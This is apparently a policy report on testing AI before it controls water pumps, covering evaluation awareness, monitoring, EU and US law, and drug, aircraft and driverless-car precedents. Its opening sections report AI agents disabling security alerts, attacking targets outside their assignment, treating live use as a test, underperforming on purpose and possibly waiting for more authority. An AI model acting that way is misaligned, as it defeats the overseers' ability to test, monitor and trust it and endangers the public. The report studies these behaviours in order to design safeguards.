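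A model can also weaken oversight without a hidden aim. Infobae reports that a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to include them. Similarly, an agent at the utility that was told to stop messaging the night staff could silence the alarm for a falling reservoir level.

A more immediate danger is that the AI mistakes real use for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published malicious software. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cyber tasks, and OpenAI reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation contributed to the attacks. If an AI controlling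 pumps took the live network for a simulation, it might try a command just to see what happens.

### Remedies

Developers can make tests more like real use. In the replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, far fewer than in Apollo's artificial environments but more than the 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. When another model had to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out the limits of such tests, and Infobae reports that the company found that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

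An AI may be able to recognise shadow mode even though the readings are live. If it orders a pump to slow down and the readings show the pump running at the same speed, it has the information to work out that nobody is carrying out its commands. The 300,000 station-hours from shadow mode are therefore still useful for finding ordinary mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence of how an AI would behave in control if it adapts to being tested.

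Pistillo and Stix know of no test that can guarantee that a model will behave as intended, though tests can reveal that it doesn't. They recommend repeating the tests in realistic settings as the stakes rise, and sending the model back to the laboratory if something worrying appears. The utility would have to rely on the developer for most of this work. Outside checks may help. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, agreed in November 2026, to examine from inside OpenAI how well the company's tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

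Researchers can also examine what happens inside the model. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in them that appear when the model recognises a test or gives a false answer. This doesn't depend on what the model writes, and OpenAI is investigating it as an alternative to reading the model's reasoning. To train a detector for these patterns, however, researchers need examples in which they already know the model is deceiving someone, and a pattern found in staged deception may not appear in real deception. A utility that rents a model on a remote server usually can't see these numbers.

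Monitoring has to continue after the last gate, and it should cover the AI's commands as well as its reasoning. According to OpenAI, many highly destructive actions would be recognisable from the action alone, but deliberate underperformance is hard to tell from an honest mistake. The utility can recognise dangerous commands more easily than most organisations can, because running a pump against a closed valve is dangerous whatever the reason.

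Dangerous commands are too rare to reveal a change in behaviour quickly, so the utility should compare how often the conventional controller refuses the AI's commands in testing and in live use. Suppose that in shadow mode it would have refused two commands per 1,000 station-hours. If the AI behaved the same way when live, the utility would expect about three refusals in the first month at two stations. Eight or more would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, and would be a good reason to stop and investigate. Road tests of diesel cars also compare test results with real use. This method would not catch an AI that was waiting until it had more authority than it has at two stations.

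Limits enforced by separate equipment work even then, because they don't depend on knowing what the AI will do. Stix and colleagues concentrate on an AI's surroundings and permissions partly because researchers understand its inner tendencies poorly. They add that ordinary malfunctions would still occur even if developers learned how to give an AI the right aims. Limits also weaken the last premise of Bostrom's argument, since an AI that never gets enough authority has nothing to wait for. But each gate loosens these limits, especially the final one, where the AI acts alone across the whole system. The utility could reasonably decide never to let a language model through that gate.

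### Narrow controllers

This problem mostly does not arise for a narrow controller that sets a pump's speed from reservoir levels, forecast demand and electricity prices. Such a controller does not plan for the next gate and cannot represent the idea of being tested. If it is frozen and has no memory or randomness, the same inputs always produce the same command. The utility can record inputs from the live network, feed them to a copy on the test rig and check that the commands match.

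The controller's behaviour can still change if live readings differ from those in the simulator. The vendor may also have tuned it to the scenarios in the acceptance test, or added a rule that recognises them. Volkswagen's software was simpler than most machine-learning controllers, but it passed emissions tests for years. The utility should therefore keep some scenarios secret from the vendor and use its own meters to measure the results in service.

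A narrow controller loses much of this advantage if a language model sets its targets. For example, the model could set a reservoir's target level at 20 per cent to save money, and the controller would keep it there. The utility would have to restrict the controller to a fixed range of targets and test the model as carefully as if it ran the pumps itself.

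## Laws and official guidance that call for testing

The utility could follow all of these steps voluntarily. Whether a law would require them depends on the country, the kind of infrastructure and what the vendor says the AI is for. The table compares eight rules. The executive order's scheme is voluntary, and the American AI Security Act is only a bill.

| Rule | Who tests | What they test | Before which event | Who checks | If nobody tests |
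|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | The company that supplies the AI system | Whether the system works as intended and meets the Act's requirements | Sale or first use | The supplier, though national authorities can investigate | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The government, if the developer agrees | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Release to other trusted partners | The government | No penalty |
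| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | AI that affects safety or people's rights | Use by the agency | The agency's own chief AI officer | The agency must stop using the AI or issue a waiver |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA | Ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons | Release, or a substantial change | The NSA | Release can go ahead if the government misses its deadline |
| Montana's 2025 law | Nobody | Nothing, but the deployer must write a risk policy | None, as the policy is due after deployment | Nobody named | No penalty named |
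| US nuclear rules | The plant's owner | Whether a change affects the plant's safety analysis | The change | The nuclear regulator, for changes that need its approval | Fines or a shutdown order |
| British nuclear site licence | The plant's operator | The changed plant | Each stage the regulator chooses | The nuclear regulator | The regulator can withhold consent or prosecute |
| US grid standard CIP-010 | Owners of the most important control centres | Whether a change weakens security controls | The change goes live | Auditors, afterwards | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day |

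### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the closest thing to a general testing law for AI in infrastructure. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under point 2 of Annex III (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

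The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. For the pump AI, this would normally be the vendor. Under Article 9, the vendor must test the AI before sale or first use, against measures and probabilistic thresholds that the vendor has set in advance. The utility's target for dangerous commands is one such threshold. But the Act requires only that the threshold suit the system's purpose and gives no figure, so a vendor could choose a limit ten times looser than the utility's and argue that it was suitable.

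The vendor also assesses its own compliance. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that Article 43 provides for either internal assessment or assessment by an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, notes that among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition. According to VDE, the European Commission can extend it to other uses.

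A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change beforehand. A provider could probably describe a routine retraining in advance, but would find it harder to describe a language model that its developer hasn't built yet.

### Whether the pump AI counts as a safety component

The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component because lawmakers were concerned that the old wording could classify too many systems as high-risk. AI that has no safety role and only optimises performance, improves efficiency or automates work no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

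The pump AI probably does count, because a bad command could let dirty groundwater into the supply, even though the vendor sells it as a way to save money, which sounds like optimisation. The vendor might reply that other equipment prevents the harm. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, supports this kind of argument. It excludes an AI that forecasts electricity demand because separate systems handle the core safety functions. But the pressure trip at each pump station would not settle the matter, since it does nothing when the pressure is too low.

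The Commission's other examples show how hard it is to decide which systems are high-risk. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, and so is an AI that adjusts traffic lights. An AI that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is not, although the Commission accepts that its errors could affect the grid's stability. AI that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not when it only adds to the information that a human operator checks. In a busy control room, these two uses may be hard to tell apart. The examples refer to guidelines that are still in draft.

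Several of the exclusions rely on a person making the final decision. That is a weak reason to exempt a system from testing, because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused few of the dangerous commands.

The vendor is the first to judge whether its product is high-risk. If it decides that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, it must record its reasons before the sale and show them to the national authorities on request.

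### Delays and exemptions in the EU

The EU postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

Even then, the duties will not cover every system. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A vendor therefore has a reason to make its first sale in November 2027 and to avoid improving the product later. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include the AI at a publicly owned water company, have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

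The Act also does little to require testing at the plant where the AI will work. The utility, a "deployer" under the Act, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign people to oversee the AI and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous. But the utility has no general duty to test the AI on its own pumps, so the worn check valve could go unnoticed even if everyone complied.

The utility would take on the vendor's duties if it built the system itself or turned a general-purpose product into a pump controller. In the second case, the original supplier would have to provide documents, disclose known faults and give access for testing. But under the amended Article 25, the supplier has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A company selling a general-purpose assistant could include this restriction in its terms of use.

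The Act allows tests in real conditions before a product goes on sale. Under Article 60, the vendor needs a plan that the national authority has approved, although 30 days without a reply usually counts as approval. The test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more, which the 312-day test in shadow mode would need. In six months, 40 stations would collect about 176,000 station-hours, enough to rule out failure rates above about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ an hour but not to show that the AI meets the target. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions, which is easy in shadow mode but harder once the AI can lower the pressure in a cracked main.

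### United States: voluntary review of models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the US Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. Developers of models above the threshold may give the government early access for up to 30 days. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly rules out using this framework as a basis for compulsory licensing.

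The public can't see how the review works. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies will know the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the public and much of the industry still don't know the threshold, which models are covered or which trusted partners get early access. Secrecy may stop developers from tuning their models to the test, but it also means the utility can't check for itself whether the model in its pump AI went through the review.

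The utility would learn little from the review about how well a model could run its pumps. A model that can't break into a computer network may still confuse readings in bar with readings in metres. Other government tests also focus on security. In May 2026, a centre within NIST agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national security risks before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

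The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is also largely voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Its voluntary measures include having internal and external auditors assess safety. The signatories lead AI developers and a chip maker, and the accord places no legal duty on a utility that buys their products.

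### United States: federal agencies and infrastructure

The federal government has stricter rules for its own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to plan how to reduce the risks. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it controls safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams, power grids and traffic systems. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the required practices in place, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply. If an agency can't inspect a vendor's model, it must test in another way, such as by sending the model questions and examining the answers.

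An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. Reporting makes the waivers visible, but the officer who grants them works for the agency that wants to use the AI. Small, temporary pilots can also be exempt.

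M-25-21 would cover a federal dam but not a city's water utility. For infrastructure in general, NIST has so far offered only Sheh and Stanley's plan for a profile. They want the profile to cover testing, fail-safe operation and the need for equipment that responds predictably. Even when finished, the profile would still be guidance. The new official term is "super intelligence", so an operator looking for newer US documents should search for that as well as "AI".

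### Bills in Congress

MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace a government review, and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the job. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline, so a model could be released before an understaffed NSA had finished testing it.

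Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several competing proposals:

- The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, ongoing safety assessments and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to be able to shut down their AI systems.
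- The SAFE AI Act, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

The shutdown proposal is the most directly relevant to the pumps, but a utility that switches off its AI also needs a working fallback.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Large developers would have to test their own models, and registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. The government could block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the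 pump AI could make 60 people seriously ill through an ordinary mistake with a valve, the government probably could not have it blocked under this bill.

Senate negotiators have also discussed requiring developers to design models to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the government block unsafe releases. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described the talks in September, when no text was public. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

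Bills that Congress has not passed before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a Republican president can veto what they pass. Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws.

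### Montana and Illinois

Montana has a law on infrastructure controlled by AI, but it requires no testing. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *Senate Bill 212*, 2025). *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires whoever deploys the AI to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The section sets no deadline for the policy, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

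An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed this requirement. A utility in Montana could therefore give the AI control of all 40 stations before it starts writing its policy.

Illinois has considered audits of AI companies in a bill, SB 315. An audit can show whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but a utility that wants AI to run its pumps would still need to know whether those tests were relevant to that job.

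### Regulators that can refuse

Regulators in some sectors can stop an operator from making a dangerous change, whether or not it involves AI. In the United States, the owner of a nuclear plant must evaluate a change before making it. The owner needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if, for example, the change could make safety equipment fail with consequences that the plant's safety analysis hasn't considered. An owner might well need permission for that reason to install an AI that could send unexpected commands to cooling pumps. The commission has been revising its rules under a presidential order of May 2025, so the exact conditions may change.

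Britain's nuclear rules are even closer to staged testing. The standard conditions of a site licence require operators to classify changes by their importance for safety and, where appropriate, to divide the work into stages. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can require operators to get its consent before starting a change or moving to the next stage. Unlike the NSA under the American AI Security Act, the regulator doesn't lose this power by taking too long to decide.

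A new type of aircraft can't enter service until the regulator has certified it. Under the EU's 2026 amendment, the Commission must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components.

Electricity regulation depends more on inspection afterwards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes standards that become compulsory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. One of these, CIP-010, requires the most important grid control centres to test software changes before using them, normally in a copy of the live system or in a way that limits the risk to it. The test must show that the change doesn't weaken the required security controls. An AI could pass this test and still overload a power line, though other standards penalise operators who exceed the grid's limits.

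American law is even weaker for water. Utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their systems, including computers and automated controls, every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. An AI could run the pumps for years before the next assessment is due. The utility must also meet legal limits on contamination, but people might drink the water before anyone discovers a violation.

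### General models in control of a plant

Rules for the most capable AI models mainly cover weapons and cyber abilities, while rules for infrastructure cover the plant, and often only its security. A general-purpose model that controls pumps can therefore comply with both even if no one has tested whether it operates the pumps safely.

What each rule covers depends partly on what triggers it. The American review of AI models applies only above a threshold of cyber capability, so it doesn't cover a model that is poor at hacking, even if that model controls a city's water. The AI Act's infrastructure rules depend on what the provider says the system is for. Nuclear rules apply when an operator changes the plant, so they cover the model in its actual role, alongside the plant's existing equipment and staff. A water regulator could use the same trigger and require evidence whenever an operator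 lets software act on its own.

Such a rule would burden utilities that only want a simple pump scheduler, and few water regulators have staff who can judge a language model. Lawmakers could limit the rule to systems that act without approval and can cause harm that other equipment wouldn't stop. Alternatively, they could rely on technology-neutral safety law, which already holds utilities responsible for the water they supply. That law gives utilities a reason to test but lets them decide how much, and it works poorly for failures so rare that most utilities will never have one.

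### The legal force of guidance

The guidance on AI in infrastructure from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners and the ten practices of October 2026 are not legally binding on private operators. After an accident, however, a court may treat published guidance as evidence of what a careful operator would have done. A utility that had skipped the recommended tests would then have to explain why. Having followed the guidance would help a utility's defence but would not guarantee its success.

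A law can also give guidance more weight by referring to it. Montana's operators must consider a recognised framework when they write their policy, though they don't have to follow every part of it. In the EU, a company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may depart from the standard, but it must then show compliance in another way.

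A utility can make guidance binding on the vendor by writing it into their contract. It could require the tests that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend, add its own limit on dangerous commands, and withhold payment until the AI passes. These terms would protect the public only as long as the utility was willing to enforce them, because the utility and the vendor could agree to drop them.

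## Staged rollout required by regulators: drugs, aircraft and driverless cars

Drug companies and aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before they move to the next stage, so they can't skip a test even if their customers agree. California has similar rules for driverless cars.

| Technology | Stages | Who can refuse | A failure that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Laboratory and animal tests, three phases of trials in people, sale | The drug regulator | Six volunteers became critically ill in a London trial in 2006 |
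| Airliners | Agreement on which rules apply, ground and flight tests, certification | The aviation regulator | Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people |
| Driverless cars in California | Tests with a safety driver, tests without one, public use | The state's motor vehicle department, and its utilities commission for passenger services | A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023 |

### The three phases of drug trials

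In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal data and trial plans. The agency has 30 days to review them and can block the trial, for instance if the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. It rarely does, and more often suggests improvements. The trials then go through three phases, which the FDA describes in *Step 3*, a guide for the public.

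| Phase | People | Length | What researchers want to know | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | Several months | How much of the drug the body tolerates | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, and its rarer side effects | 25 to 30% |

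Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 30 drop out there, 47 in phase 2 and 16 or 17 in phase 3, which leaves six or seven. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023 and reports a similar 6.7 per cent chance of approval for a drug entering phase 1, down from 7.9 per cent three years earlier. Companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons, so these figures don't measure how many were dangerous. They do show that a drug can fail at a late stage after a company has spent years on it.

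The later phases involve more people partly to find rarer side effects. If none of 80 volunteers has a particular reaction, the zero-failure formula gives 95 per cent confidence only that it affects fewer than about 4 people in 100. With 3,000 patients, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000. A side effect that affects one person in 10,000 would have only a 26 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of that size, so monitoring has to continue after the drug goes on sale.

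### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The FDA must now approve a drug before it is sold, but under a 1938 law, a manufacturer could start selling a new drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days. The William S. Merrell Company wanted to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, rejected it because the safety evidence was mostly anecdotal.

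In other countries, thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. The United States had 17 such births linked to thalidomide, although the FDA had never approved it. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the company had already supplied the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge. The law at the time let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research, so Kelsey could stop the sale of thalidomide but not its earlier distribution to doctors.

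In October 1962, Congress unanimously passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law also stopped them from selling a drug just because the FDA had not ruled on it within 60 days. The deadline in the American AI Security Act would work much like that old 60-day limit.

The 1962 law also made the FDA re-examine the drugs it had approved since 1938, which it had assessed only for safety. It judged roughly one in three of them ineffective, but took until 1984 to complete 98 per cent of the review. Rechecking products approved under a weak standard can therefore take decades, and people continue to use them in the meantime.

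### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, a research company in London first tested TGN1412 in people. The drug, an antibody that stimulates certain immune cells, had caused no detectable harm in animals. Six healthy men received it and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who were among the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, describe the severe immune reaction that followed in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*.

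The staff started the eight infusions ten minutes apart, so the last began 70 minutes after the first. The earliest headaches came 50 minutes after infusion, when at least five of the men had already been given their infusions. Within 16 hours, all six who had received the drug were critically ill, with lung and kidney damage. All six survived, one after 21 days in intensive care. Under the trial plan, blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the results weren't available while the men were deteriorating.

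Later laboratory work showed that the supposedly low starting dose was close to the dose that stimulates the immune system most. The animal tests had misled the researchers about the dose, much as a simulator in which 40 check valves work perfectly would mislead the utility. But all six men had symptoms within about 95 minutes, so if the staff had waited two hours after the first dose, probably only one man would have been harmed.

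An expert group appointed by the British government recommended this kind of delay. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that, for drugs of this type, the group wanted the first dose to go to one person, followed by enough time for any reaction to develop.

In January 2016, a volunteer died in a drug trial in Rennes, France. The research centre had given five others another dose the morning after he went to hospital. Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design* reports that European regulators took the case into account when they revised their advice. The revised version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), calls for one person to receive the drug before the rest of a group, and for a review of the data before the next group starts.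 In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious reaction that may be due to the drug, or two severe but less serious ones in the same group. Researchers can extend the review period if the trial plan allows it, but they must formally amend the plan to shorten the period before a higher dose.

The utility could apply the rule about the first dose to the two stations where it plans to let the AI act alone. Starting one a few weeks before the other would be safer. As with a drug, the right interval depends on how slowly the harm develops. Staff would notice a burst main at once, but they may take weeks to notice that a reservoir is falling a little lower each night.

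Drugs can also reach patients with less evidence than the three phases normally provide. For some serious diseases, the FDA approves a drug on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company agrees to complete further trials. Some of these trials have finished years late. Once a drug is on sale, American doctors can also prescribe it for conditions the FDA never considered, or to patients the trials left out. The FDA therefore has more control over which drugs companies sell than over how doctors use them.

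### How regulators certify an aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply, then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the aircraft meets them. FAA pilots also fly it. After certification, the FAA can order changes or ground every aircraft of that type.

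The system has an excellent safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The United States had lost only one airline passenger in more than ten years.

An aircraft based on an earlier model can go through a shorter process. Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, and received approval in March 2017. Under the rule for changed products, a manufacturer must reassess the parts it changes and anything they affect, but not the rest of the aircraft. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but thought it dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes and with how pilots would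 cope.

### How MCAS changed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. As the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains, Boeing added software called MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. If the nose was angled too far above the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then modified it to act at low speed as well. This required larger movements, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described this as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. Boeing didn't update some of the certification documents or identify how the change could add to the pilots' workload. The equivalent for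 a utility would be giving an AI system more authority without sending it back to an earlier stage of testing.

The aircraft also had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says this broke an FAA requirement and a long-standing principle of aviation engineering. A test flight with working sensors would not have exposed the problem, so testers would have had to feed MCAS a false reading and see how the pilots coped with everything that followed, including the other alarms.

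### What the FAA delegated and what it did not know

The FAA allows selected Boeing employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Most aviation authorities do something similar, because manufacturers have expertise that the authorities lack. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the MAX. The review team didn't object to this, provided the FAA supervised the work properly. But the FAA office responsible was short of specialists, some of its engineers knew little about key parts of the aircraft, and it didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. There were also signs that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had come under undue pressure.

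Boeing was responsible for some of what the FAA did not know about MCAS. During certification, MCAS was removed from the draft manual for pilots, and the FAA board that set pilots' training requirements was not fully aware of the system. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the international reviewers faulted Boeing for withholding key information from pilots and regulators.

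In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

### Two crashes and the inquiries

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit realised what was wrong and told the crew to cut the power to the tail control. They landed safely, but the captain didn't mention in his report how they had regained control. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

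The FAA told airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem, but let the MAX keep flying. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. Its power to withdraw an approval was therefore as important as its power to refuse one, but it withdrew approval only after the second crash.

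The committee's report blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote it, and their language is harsher than that of the international reviewers, who phrased some of their criticisms as questions. But the two inquiries agree on the main weaknesses. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, and the reviewers also warned that a complex aircraft can meet every rule and still be unsafe.

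Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA (2021) reviewed a redesign of MCAS. The first safety issues it listed were the original system's dependence on a single sensor and its repeated commands. In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee (2020) backed a bill that would require the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, and would fine anyone in the company who interfered with them. That December, Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification. The law still allowed manufacturers' engineers to act for the FAA, because the agency could not easily replace them.

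### Driverless cars in California

The United States has no federal approval stage for driverless cars comparable to an aircraft's type certificate, which leaves much of the decision to the states. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for each of three successive stages: testing its cars with a person ready to take over, testing them without one, and opening them to the public. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

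The DMV relies heavily on the companies' own evidence. It does not run its own driving test, and a company applying for public use has to certify that it has tested its cars and considers them safe. In April 2025, the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 miles at each testing stage. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the cars crash less than once every 17,000 miles or so, which is not much more than a typical American drives in a year. Comparing their death rate with that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of miles.

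In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the first permit, arguing that they didn't need one because a person was watching them. The state cancelled the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber took them to Arizona, which required no comparable permit.

One of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each car from two to one, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while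 its own software was driving. The board criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight. A Californian permit might not have prevented the crash, since testing under it would also have relied on a safety driver.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through California's permit stages. In August 2023, the state's utilities commission allowed it to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software wrongly classified the accident as a side collision, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. A test with a dummy in the road could have revealed this only if the test continued after the first impact.

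The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about them. The main dispute was whether Cruise had told officials about the dragging. Lawyers hired by the company found that its staff had tried to play officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December.

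Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has done much better. By 2025, it was carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Their peer-reviewed paper reports 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of the data because companies must report crashes to the federal government. The paper is weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers at the national average would have caused fewer than one death over that distance.

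Expansion also exposed a gap in Waymo's testing. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo issued a recall, which for a driverless car can mean another software update. A good average over millions of miles had not shown how the cars would behave in this uncommon situation, in which children might be crossing the road.

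### Hold points at a nuclear reactor

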